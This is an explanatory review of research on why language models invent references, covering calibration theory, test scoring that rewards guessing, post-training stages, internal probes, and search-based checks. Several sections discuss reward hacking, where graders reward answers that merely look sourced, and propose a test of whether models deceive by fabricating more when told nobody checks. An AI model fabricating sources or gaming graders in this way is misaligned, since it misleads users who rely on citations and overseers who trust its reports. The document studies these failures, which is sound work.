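In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove that a model can invent facts because it predicts text well, even if its training text contains no errors. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. The argument has four steps:

1. A good predictor is calibrated, which means that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in real text.
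2. New text will contain facts that were absent from the training data. Their share is about equal to the share of training facts that appeared exactly once, a result known as the Good–Turing estimate.
3. A calibrated model must therefore give about that much probability to statements it has never seen.
4. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

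This gives a minimum rate of hallucination:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

If half of the posts about people's lunches appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model will invent about half of its statements about lunches.

Kalai and Vempala argue that references are different. Authors and institutions advertise their publications, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on a CV, a university page and several indexes. Few publications appear only once, so the minimum rate is close to zero. They conclude that models have no statistical reason to invent references, even to obscure publications, though they make an exception for very recent work.

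The conclusion follows if publications do recur in this way. Kalai and Vempala infer that they do from how publishing works, not from a count of training data. A minimum near zero means that the data contain enough information for a sufficiently good model to get references right, but the actual rate can still be high. GPT-4.1 recalled papers with dozens of citations poorly, even though those papers presumably appear in dozens of documents, so a few repetitions evidently aren't enough. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity as a possible cause, since a model's weights have to store much more than bibliographies. The theorem therefore explains why models invent facts like what someone ate for lunch better than it explains why they invent references.

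*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Apart from small corrections, a model's error rate when writing will also be at least about twice its error rate when sorting an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. A model that misclassifies 10% of the mix should therefore produce errors at least about 20% of the time.

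*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an example in which ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. They gave three different wrong titles, with dates from 2002 to 2007. The actual dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from 2001.

Inventing sources is still avoidable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would predict ordinary text poorly. Base training does little to encourage this behavior because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, writers of the training text rarely stop to admit that they have no idea. Post-training could teach a model to decline, so the remaining question is why it so often doesn't.

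### Scoring that favours a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right averages *p* points by guessing and gets 0 by declining, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero.

A penalty for errors changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that a guess earns on average

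*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula.)

| Chance of being right | Guess, no penalty | Guess, 3-point penalty | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | 0 |

Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but its scoring guide could still rank that response below one with invented details.

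The arithmetic is sound, but it describes tests, not training. The argument holds only if developers also train or select models for high scores on such tests, and if the resulting habit of guessing carries over to references. None of the ten tests is mainly about references.

Training experiments show that a scoring rule can lead models to guess instead of declining. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on the same questions with two different rewards. One gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. They also fine-tuned a copy on correct answers, without a reward. For the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the results over four sets of factual questions, which it answered without looking anything up.

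| Additional training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Reward that treats declining as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward that treats declining as better than an error | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Changing the value of one response cut wrong answers from 63.3% to 20.5% and lowered correct answers by about 6 percentage points. For Qwen2.5 7B, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 12.9%, and correct answers fell from 28.6% to 18.6%.

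The difference comes from the training method, which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When declining and answering wrongly both score −1, training favours neither, and declining scores below average whenever another answer in the group is correct, so the model gradually stops declining. If declining scores 0, it scores higher than a wrong answer, and the model can continue to do it.

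*KARL* (2026) also reports that rewarding only correct answers eliminated abstention on short factual questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), every model tested became much less likely to refuse unanswerable questions after reinforcement learning. OpenAI tried to produce the opposite effect by training GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure.

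These experiments used short-answer questions, and the graders knew the correct answers. The incentive to guess could be stronger for references. On a marked quiz, a wrong guess scores no higher than saying "I don't know", but an invented reference scores as high as a real one if the grader doesn't look it up.

### Rewards for looking supported

Naboulsi asks whether fabricated references are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a substitute for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the goal is an answer that has sources, and the substitute is an answer that looks as if it does. The argument runs as follows:

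1. Graders in post-training prefer answers that appear to have sources.
2. Most graders don't check whether the sources exist, because checking is slow and expensive.
3. An invented source therefore scores as well as a real one, and better than an admission that the model knows none.
4. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

If this is right, models should invent more sources as post-training proceeds, and making them larger won't necessarily help.

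The fourth premise describes how this kind of training works. The second is plausible for ordinary preference training, though some newer rewards do check. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes one that compares each answer with web pages retrieved in advance. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains models to write and answer peer reviews, with a penalty of −1 if any reference is missing from the model's search results.

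The first premise needs evidence about what graders prefer. Naboulsi built an artificial judge that used only four features of an answer: the number of references, their format, how plausible the author names looked, and how plausible the venues looked. It had no information about whether the references existed. Naboulsi trained it on 14,400 answers from Llama-based models, half of them post-trained, and then tested it on 3,600 pairs of answers from the base and final versions of OLMo 2. The judge preferred the final version's answer in 86% of pairs.

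The judge apparently learned which features distinguish post-trained answers from base ones, so the 86% shows only that the same features mark post-trained answers in another model family. It doesn't show that human graders, or the reward models that developers use, prefer those features. Naboulsi makes the more modest claim that a simple judge that ignored whether sources exist would favour the model that fabricates more.

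The preference came mainly from the number of references. In pairs where both answers had the same number, it fell to 51.6%, and Naboulsi concludes that the judge rewards quantity rather than a convincing appearance. But 856 of those 904 pairs were ties, presumably because neither answer cited anything, and each tie counts as half a preference. In the other 48 pairs, the judge chose the post-trained answer 38 times. Appearance may therefore matter too, but 48 pairs are too few to measure how much.

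### Fabrication at each stage of training

Naboulsi tested the prediction about post-training by comparing the three base models with their later versions, from supervised fine-tuning through preference optimisation to the final release. For questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases.

The reward-hacking argument predicts a large rise in fabrications, but much of the rise came during supervised fine-tuning, which trains models on example answers without a grader. Across all questions, the odds of a fabrication were 10 times the base models' odds after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times after preference optimisation, and the final stage added nothing. Rewards could still have contributed indirectly if the example answers came from people or models that favoured answers with sources.

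We can also calculate from the published totals how often answers that cited anything contained a fabrication. The table lists that share beneath the share for all answers, with the four prompts combined.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, all answers | 3% | 34% | 49% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 13B, answers that cite | 62% | 62% | 64% | 63% |
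| Llama 3.1 8B, all answers | 9% | 36% | 51% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answers that cite | 44% | 57% | 63% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all answers | 9% | 29% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, answers that cite | 48% | 42% | 48% | 48% |

In two of the three families, answers that cited something were about as likely to contain a fabrication after post-training as before, but the models cited far more often. The smaller Llama did get worse, partly because the average number of references in its answers with citations rose from about 1.2 to 1.8. The comparison is rough because the base models cited in few answers and may have done so on different questions. Still, it suggests that post-training mostly taught the models to offer sources and left their ability to recall them about as poor as before.

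Supervised fine-tuning could teach a model to invent sources even if it is never rewarded for supplying them. If nearly every example contains a full answer, the model learns to answer whether or not it has the information. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on correct answers eliminated declining altogether. When they fine-tuned another copy with "I don't know" as the answer to any question the model had failed in 256 attempts, it declined about 47% of the time. The choice of examples therefore appears able to teach a model either to answer regardless or to decline.

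Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained small models on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar facts. The models' accuracy on other facts they had known fell by about 15 percentage points, but it held steady when they trained only on familiar facts. The loss came mainly from new facts interfering with similar old ones. Adding facts about invented names that resembled real ones caused forgetting, while adding up to a million facts about random codes caused almost none. Such forgetting would make references less accurate, so it might have contributed to the smaller Llama's decline, but it can't explain why all three models began to cite so much more.

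Naboulsi had predicted more specifically that the rise would be steepest for obscure works, because a model is unlikely to remember the real source and so would be most likely to invent one. The results did not support this. Among the original twelve models, the odds of a fabrication grew only 9% faster with each stage for obscure works than for well-known ones, a difference that could easily be chance. In the larger analysis of fifteen models, the odds grew 7% more slowly for obscure works. The larger analysis had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, compared with 73% for the original one.

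The odds of fabrication grew significantly more slowly for nonexistent works than for well-known ones. This may be because the base models already fabricated more often for nonexistent works, which left less room for an increase, but Naboulsi didn't test this.

The failed prediction is only modest evidence against reward hacking, because the reward-hacking argument doesn't clearly imply that prediction. A grader who never checks sources would reward them on every kind of question, which would produce a general rise like the one Naboulsi found. But one would also expect a general rise if sources weren't rewarded at all.

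### Following the instruction

Post-training teaches a model to do what the user asks. When a user asks for two references in a standard format, a reply that gives none fails the task. A model that has learned to comply, and can't check its output against a catalogue, will produce two entries in the right format whether or not the sources exist. On this view, invented references are a side effect of training models to follow requests, and they can appear even if that training never rewarded citations specifically.

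Models' tendency to follow instructions accounts for much of the same evidence. This explanation predicts that fabrication will jump for all kinds of question at supervised fine-tuning, where models first learn to follow instructions. It also predicts that a request for sources will raise fabrication in assistants but not in base models that ignore the request. Qwen2.5-72B, the base model that fabricated more when asked for sources, fits if it had already learned to respond to requests. In Naser's control condition, which forbade citations, the models gave none. Naboulsi accepts that compliance could explain the effect of asking for citations, because the comparison with longer answers rules out length as the cause but not compliance.

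Obedience is a weaker explanation for references that nobody requested. Naboulsi's post-trained models often fabricated references even under the neutral prompt, though a model might treat a question about a particular work as an implied request. Chatbots that always give references when answering surgical questions are harder to explain as obedience, unless their developers gave them standing instructions to provide sources.

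The two explanations also overlap. Developers reward models for following instructions, and a grader who checks only that a response contains the two references the user asked for will reward an invented pair. The remaining dispute is whether training also rewards citing sources in itself, so that a model learns to supply them even when its instructions don't require it.

### Changing the reward

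To settle this, researchers would have to change the reward during training, which Naboulsi's study didn't do. They could start with several copies of one fine-tuned model and train them on the same requests, changing only how the grader treats references:

- For one copy, the grader gives extra points for references without checking them.
- For another, the grader removes all references before scoring the answer, but still rewards obedience to other instructions.
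- For a third, the grader looks up each reference and gives +1 for a real one, 0 for an admission that the model knows none, and −1 for an invented one.

The comparison between the first two copies matters most. If rewarding answers for looking supported causes fabrication, the copy rewarded for unchecked references should fabricate more, even when nobody asks for sources. If obedience is enough to cause it, both should fabricate about equally often. The researchers would also need to confirm that both copies follow other instructions equally well.

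The third copy would test whether penalties reduce fabrication, but not what causes it. Penalties could work even if obedience had caused the fabrication, just as Wei and colleagues' reward reduced wrong answers that mostly predated their training.

Training the third copy might also be difficult. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a suitable reward for "I don't know" cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers to multiple-choice medical questions from 32.5% to 10.3%, with the model declining 41% of the time. The same approach failed on open-ended questions because the model so rarely said "I don't know" that training had almost nothing to reinforce. A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, declined all of the medical questions. Requests for references are also open-ended, so the copies would probably need training on some examples of declining before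 reinforcement learning began.

The grader's mistakes would also matter. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* can compare references with a log of search results, but a closed-book model has no log, so its grader would have to search bibliographic databases. If the grader failed to find real but obscure works, the penalties would teach the model to avoid citing them.

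## Whether a model can tell its invented references from real ones

Penalising invented references can teach a model when to decline only if recalling a work differs detectably from making one up. Otherwise, the model can avoid the penalty only by citing fewer references, both real and invented. Researchers often ask whether a model knows that a reference is invented, and Agrawal and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks.

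Researchers have tested separately whether a model's answers about a work stay consistent, whether its internal state differs for real and invented works, and whether it answers correctly when asked if a work exists. The tests are separate because a model might describe an invented book inconsistently but fail to say that it's invented when asked, or the reverse. A person who has made up a book will usually struggle to describe it the same way twice, and can also say that it's made up.

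### Asking who wrote it

In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues borrowed a technique from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions. Two witnesses can easily both say yes to "Was the suspect holding a gun?", but they are less likely to invent the same detailed description. The method has four steps:

1. The model lists five titles on a topic in computer science.
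2. In three separate sessions, it names the authors of each title, with settings that let the answers vary.
3. The same model compares the lists in pairs and estimates how much they overlap, from 0 to 100%. Any answer that isn't a list of authors counts as no overlap.
4. The average overlap becomes the title's score, from 0 to 1.

GPT-4 suggested *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, a real textbook, and named the same authors every time, so the title scored 1 for overlap. For the nonexistent "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", two sessions produced author lists with no name in common, so their overlap was 0. When asked directly whether the survey existed, the model answered yes.

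The researchers collected 1,000 titles from each of six models and treated a title as real if a Bing search for the exact words returned any results. By that test, GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles and the other models between 59.6% and 76.7%.

AUROC is the usual measure of how well scores separate two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen real reference scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, questions about a work's authors reached 0.878. Asking directly whether the work existed, ten times, and counting the yeses did about as well, at 0.887. The author questions worked better than direct questions for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but neither worked well for the two smaller Llama models.

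Agrawal and colleagues published the scores of 30 real and 30 invented titles from each of two models. The table shows how many would pass a cut-off of 0.5.

| Model | Real titles that pass | Invented titles that pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| ChatGPT | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Most of the errors are real works that fail the test. GPT-4 produced the real title "High-Level Synthesis for Real-time Digital Signal Processing" but couldn't name its authors consistently, so the title scored 0. A model can evidently reproduce a title without having retained who wrote it.

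Invented titles tend to pass the test when they resemble famous ones. GPT-4 made up "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three sessions credited it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test therefore measures how strongly a title suggests particular authors, which is only a rough guide to whether the work exists.

### References that recur

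A simpler check is to repeat the original request and see which references reappear. Naser sent each request three times to each of ten models and compared the titles.

| Where the title appeared | Share matched to a real work |
|---|---|
| One of a model's three runs | 28.6% |
| Two or three of its runs | 88.9% |
| One model's answers only | 16.5% |
| Two models' answers | 87.4% |
| Three or more models' answers | 95.6% |

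A well-memorised paper is a probable answer every time, while an invented title is one of many combinations that would have done equally well.

The contrast in Naser's data is probably exaggerated, though. The study's totals seem to include prompts that gave every model the same list of papers to choose from. If the comparison includes them too, many titles recurred because the models copied them from the list. The strict scoring rule also counts slightly garbled titles of real papers as unmatched, and these are less likely to recur word for word.

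*GhostCite* supports the general finding in a test that supplied no lists. It repeated its prompts and calculated a stability score, which is 1 minus the ratio of different titles to total references. In all 13 models, real references were more stable than invented ones. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real references and 0.04 for invented ones, so 100 of its real references would contain about 49 different titles, and 100 of its invented ones about 96. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated its invented references more often, scoring 0.23.

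Recurrence is useful evidence that a work exists, but not proof. The phantom article credited to Williamson recurs because its parts are predictable. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistake, so agreement among three models from one developer is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated ones. Discarding every reference that appears only once would lose many real works, since more than a quarter of such references in Naser's data were real.

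### What the text alone reveals

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference, through 27 features such as title length, number of authors and year. Its AUROC was 0.876 on references held out at random. When Naser trained it on references from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth, its AUROC averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. References labelled hallucinated had slightly fewer authors on average than confirmed ones (1.81 compared with 2.07), and 5% of them used "et al.", compared with 22% of the confirmed ones.

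The classifier doesn't query the model that wrote the reference, so its success can't show whether that model can tell invented references from real ones. The classifier may not be detecting invention at all, because more than half of the references labelled hallucinated are probably real. The labels also depend partly on whether the authors and year match a database record, so author details are linked to the label by design.

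Even when the classifier is tested on an unseen model, some of the test references may also be in its training data, because models cite many of the same papers. A famous paper has much the same title length, year and author list whichever model cites it. Holding out whole topics would be a stricter test.

### Signals inside the network

Researchers can also check whether the numbers a model computes as it processes a reference differ between real and invented references. They do this with a probe, a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. They train it on labelled examples and test it on new ones.

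Naboulsi probed a compressed copy of the final post-trained version of the smaller Llama 3.1, because the planned 70-billion-parameter model was too large for the available hardware. The first probe learned to separate true from false statements about general knowledge and science. It did very well on statements it hadn't seen, with an AUROC of 0.947, but its AUROC was only 0.434 on 4,587 references the model had written.

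The value was below 0.5 but within the range of chance, so it doesn't show that the probe had the answer backwards. When Naboulsi shuffled the training labels and repeated the test 20 times, the results ran from 0.398 to 0.625. Probes on the model's other layers did no better than 0.528.

The second probe was trained on the references themselves and scored 0.886 on references from questions not used in training. The model's internal state therefore differs between real and invented references, but not in the way it differs between true and false statements in general.

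The probe could have been detecting hard questions instead of invented references. To check, Naboulsi trained a second probe to predict how often the base model cited anything when answering each question, as a stand-in for difficulty. That probe barely separated real references from invented ones (0.522). But the stand-in is crude because it rests on four answers per question and measures the model's tendency to cite more than the subject's obscurity.

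A more serious possibility is that the successful probe relied on surface details of the reference, such as the number of authors and the journal name, which a model's internal state also encodes. Naser's classifier reached a similar AUROC from such details alone, although on different references and with questionable labels. Training a text-only classifier on Naboulsi's references would show how much the internal state adds.

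Chen and colleagues trained separate probes on Qwen2.5-32B for each field of a reference, such as the title or author list. Each probe detected errors in its own field well (AUROC 0.81 to 0.92) but performed close to chance on the other fields (0.46 to 0.59). Probes for Mistral Small 24B transferred better between fields, so the separation depends on the model.

These results are evidence against a single internal marker for "invented", at least in Qwen. They may also partly reflect surface details. The probe for wrong years worked best at layer 2 of 64, where the model has done little processing of the text, so the probe may have learned only which years are most often wrong.

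### Changing the neurons

A probe can show that a signal is present, but not that it affects what the model writes. To test for an effect, Chen and colleagues searched 1.77 million neurons, the small units whose outputs the network combines at each layer, for those whose activity best predicted an error in each field. They kept only neurons picked in more than 60% of 20 repeated selections, which left 224 for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs.

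They then had the model write new references while they multiplied the activity of one field's neurons by four or set it to zero. For comparison, they also switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the share of references in which the targeted field was correct.

| Field | Unchanged | Activity × 4 | Switched off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
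| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the neurons made every field worse, which Chen and colleagues regard as the clearest evidence that these neurons cause errors. But the study did not amplify random neurons for comparison, and a large enough disturbance to almost any part of a network can damage its output. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced correct author lists to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, which looks more like a general breakdown than a specific effect on titles.

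Switching the neurons off did not reliably improve accuracy. It raised accuracy by about six percentage points for titles and authors, made almost no difference to DOIs, and lowered accuracy for years and venues. Each condition had only about 100 references, so the six-point gain is about six references and could easily be chance.

The targeted neurons look better when compared with the random ones, but the random result is odd because switching off at most 224 randomly chosen neurons out of 1.77 million lowered title accuracy by 16 points. Such a large drop from so few neurons suggests the experiment needs repeating on more topics before anyone relies on the comparison.

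### Verdicts worse than guessing

The most direct test is to show a model a reference and ask whether it is real. *GhostCite* gave each of 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references from its audit of published papers, one at a time, with web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. The models were right 38% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst, at 27%. Only ERNIE 4.5 scored above 50%, by rejecting all 50 invalid references and 44 of the valid ones.

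Flipping a coin would score about 50%. So would calling everything valid, or everything invalid. With equal numbers of each kind,

accuracy = (share of valid references accepted + share of invalid references rejected) / 2

Accuracy falls below 50% only when a model accepts invalid references more often than valid ones. A general tendency to say yes can't cause this by itself, because it raises the share of valid references accepted and lowers the share of invalid references rejected by the same amount. On average, these models accepted 30% of the valid references and 54% of the invalid ones. Reversing every verdict would have raised their accuracy to 62%.

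Bad luck can't explain these low scores. Nine of the 13 models scored 40% or less, which someone flipping a coin would do only about 3% of the time. The verdicts therefore carried some information about the references, but the opposite verdicts would have been right more often.

The choice of references may be responsible. The invalid references had already got past authors and reviewers, and some of those in the audit were garbled titles of real papers. A model that recognises AugMix, for example, may accept a reference that gets its title wrong. The researchers don't explain how they chose the valid references, but they may have used ones that their program had wrongly flagged and that people had found only after a long search. If so, the 50 would have looked unusually doubtful.

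The instructions could have made this worse, because each model had to answer "true" only if the title, authors, year and venue were all accurate, while the audit's program checked only titles. A model that followed the instructions strictly would reject a real paper with the wrong year, but the audit might have labelled it valid. A mistake in the labels could also produce scores below chance, so it would be worth having people judge the same 100 references under the same instructions.

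This result is very different from the AUROC of 0.887 that Agrawal and colleagues obtained by asking GPT-4 whether its own titles existed. The two figures can be compared because the AUROC of a single yes-or-no answer is the average of the two shares in the formula above, which here is 0.38. The gap must therefore come from the models, the references or the instructions, not from the choice of measure.

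GPT-4 was judging titles it had just produced, many of them generic, and the test was only whether they existed. Dahl and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could usually distinguish real court cases from invented ones, while GPT-3.5 accepted most of the invented ones as real. Some models can evidently give useful judgments on some kinds of reference, but a user cannot tell whether any single judgment is reliable from the judgment alone.

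### Why a readable signal isn't a lie

A probe's success isn't enough to show that a model is lying, in the usual sense of saying something it believes to be false in order to mislead. The researcher chose the labels and trained the probe to find whatever pattern matched them, and the model may not use that pattern when it writes. Naboulsi therefore doesn't claim that the model knows a reference is fake or that it is trying to deceive.

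Even finding the correct answer inside a model wouldn't show that the model was hiding it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied short factual questions, such as where someone was born. In a substantial share of the wrong answers, they could decode the first token of the right answer from the model's middle layers. The right token had some support, but a competing token had more at the final step, sometimes partly because the competing token was a more common word.

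Ruscio and Thompson then raised the right token's support to the level typical of the model's successful answers. In most of the models, this corrected the first token in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. The models weren't concealing the answer, because they could recall only part of it. The same could easily happen with a reference, where a model may recall the first author but none of the others.

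Evidence of lying about references would have to establish several further things:

- **The signal comes early enough.** Naboulsi and Chen and colleagues both measured it over the words of the reference itself. A mismatch between a title and its authors may become detectable only after the model has written them.
- **It reflects existence, not familiarity.** It would have to separate invented works from real but obscure ones that look just as plausible.
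- **The model uses it.** Changing the signal, and nothing else, should change whether the model gives the reference or admits that it has none.
- **The model can report it.** When asked neutrally and repeatedly, the model should say that the work doesn't exist, yet present it as real in another conversation.
- **The false claim serves a purpose.** The model should invent more references when doing so is likely to succeed.

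The last condition would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give a model the same requests, telling it in some runs that someone will look up every reference and in others that nobody can. They would count only citations of works that the model consistently identifies as nonexistent when asked neutrally. If it cited those works mainly when told that nobody could check, that would be evidence of deception. If it cited them equally often either way, a habit of answering regardless would be the simpler explanation.

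## What web search and permission to decline change

A model without search that is asked for sources has to recall them or make them up. Search gives it real pages to cite, and a prompt that accepts uncertainty lets it cite nothing. Both reduce the number of invented references. But with search, the model still makes many claims that the real works it cites don't support, and permission to decline also removes good references.

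### Real references, unsupported claims

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models under constant pressure to cite. Their benchmark has 950 questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. All those papers date from 2023 or earlier, so the models could have seen them in training.

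Each conversation has three turns. The model answers a question, and then another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

For law, research and medicine, a program checks the citations in four steps:

1. A language model picks out claims that have a citation attached. It skips expressions of doubt, so a model loses nothing by admitting that it is unsure.
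2. The program searches the web for the cited work, in up to five rounds, and opens web pages and PDFs instead of relying on search-engine snippets.
3. It selects the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5-mini judges whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as a hallucination.

One example cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA to support the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The reference is correct, but the paper says the answers should not change over time.

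To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 questions from each of these three subjects and checked up to five claims per answer. Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the team counted a programming answer as a hallucination if it used software packages or functions that don't exist.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
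| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The averages combine two different measures, a share of claims and, for programming, a share of answers. Excluding programming, search lowered the rate from 71% to 31% for Opus and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2. On law, search made no clear difference for GPT-5.2. Its rate rose by two points, which is less than the variation between its reasoning settings, where rates ranged from 25.7% to 33.5% without search.

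For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting that from the overall rate gives the share of claims whose reference was correct but did not support them.

| Research questions | Reference wrong or nonexistent | Reference correct, claim unsupported | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
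| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Web search removed about four fifths of the bad references in both models. Among claims with a correct reference, the share that the reference did not support fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus. Because GPT-5.2 also gave many more correct references, claims with a correct but unsupportive reference remained about the same share of all its claims.

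Not all the bad references were fabricated. Under the published instructions for judging legal citations, a reference fails if any detail is wrong, including the year or a page number, and Fan and colleagues describe the instructions for the other subjects as similar. The 7.0% for Opus is therefore closer to an upper limit on invented references. A claim also fails if the source only partly supports it.

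Two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims from ten answers. The program agreed with them on 97% of the references but only 88% of the judgements about whether a claim was supported. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of those judgements. Some of the program's errors could come from the 1,500-word limit, since a supported claim looks unsupported if the program leaves out the passage that supports it.

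A paper's title may appear on many web pages, but its detailed findings may appear only in the full text. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages and GPT more research papers, which they think explains Claude's lower rate of unsupported claims. If so, some of Claude's advantage comes from citing sources that are easier for a model to read, and a researcher who needs the original papers would benefit less from it.

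In the three subjects with citations, error rates also rose in later turns, partly because the models repeated their own mistakes. Fan and colleagues checked seven model versions for this and found that 4% to 20% of the wrong references in the first answer appeared again later.

All these models came out between August and December 2025, so the rates may no longer describe the leading products.

Specialised search tools also hallucinate. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found that commercial legal research tools did so between 17% and 33% of the time. That is well below the 58% that Dahl and colleagues found for GPT-4 answering closed-book, but the questions were different. Magesh and colleagues counted any answer that was wrong or misdescribed its source, so their figures aren't rates of invented cases. Naboulsi points out that a tool with access to the case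 law may still retrieve the wrong case.

### Links that lead nowhere

A model with search usually cites web pages, and it can get the address wrong. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* checked links that ten commercial models and agents had given in response to 100 research queries. It also put 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields to three newer models and checked 168,021 links.

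When a link returned an error, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called a dead link "stale" if the archive had a copy and "hallucinated" if it had none. These are the results for six of the ten systems.

| System | Links | Dead | Dead and never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
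| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Deep research agents search repeatedly and then write a long report. The researchers conclude that such agents invent links more often than models that search once, at 10.7% compared with 4.8%. But they tested only two agents, and Gemini's supplied nearly three quarters of the links. OpenAI's agent invented links less often than the average for models that search once. Gemini's agent gave about 113 links per query, and around 15 of them in a typical report were dead links that the archive had never recorded. OpenAI's gave about 41, of which one or two were dead and unrecorded.

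The paper calls its hallucination rates lower bounds, but they could also be too high, because a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would count as hallucinated. The rates also aren't comparable with fabrication rates for references, because the work behind a dead link may exist at another address, and a working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

The split between stale and never-archived links gives a clue to where the links came from. A search engine's index always contains some pages that have since gone offline, so a model that copies its links from search results should sometimes give a stale one. Four OpenAI models, including the two in the table, gave about 110 dead links in total, and none was stale. The researchers think these models may have composed the addresses themselves.

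They then tried a correction method. Three models answered 435 of the expert questions with a tool called urlhealth, which tests whether a link works and checks the archive if it doesn't. The models could replace bad links before finishing their answers.

| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

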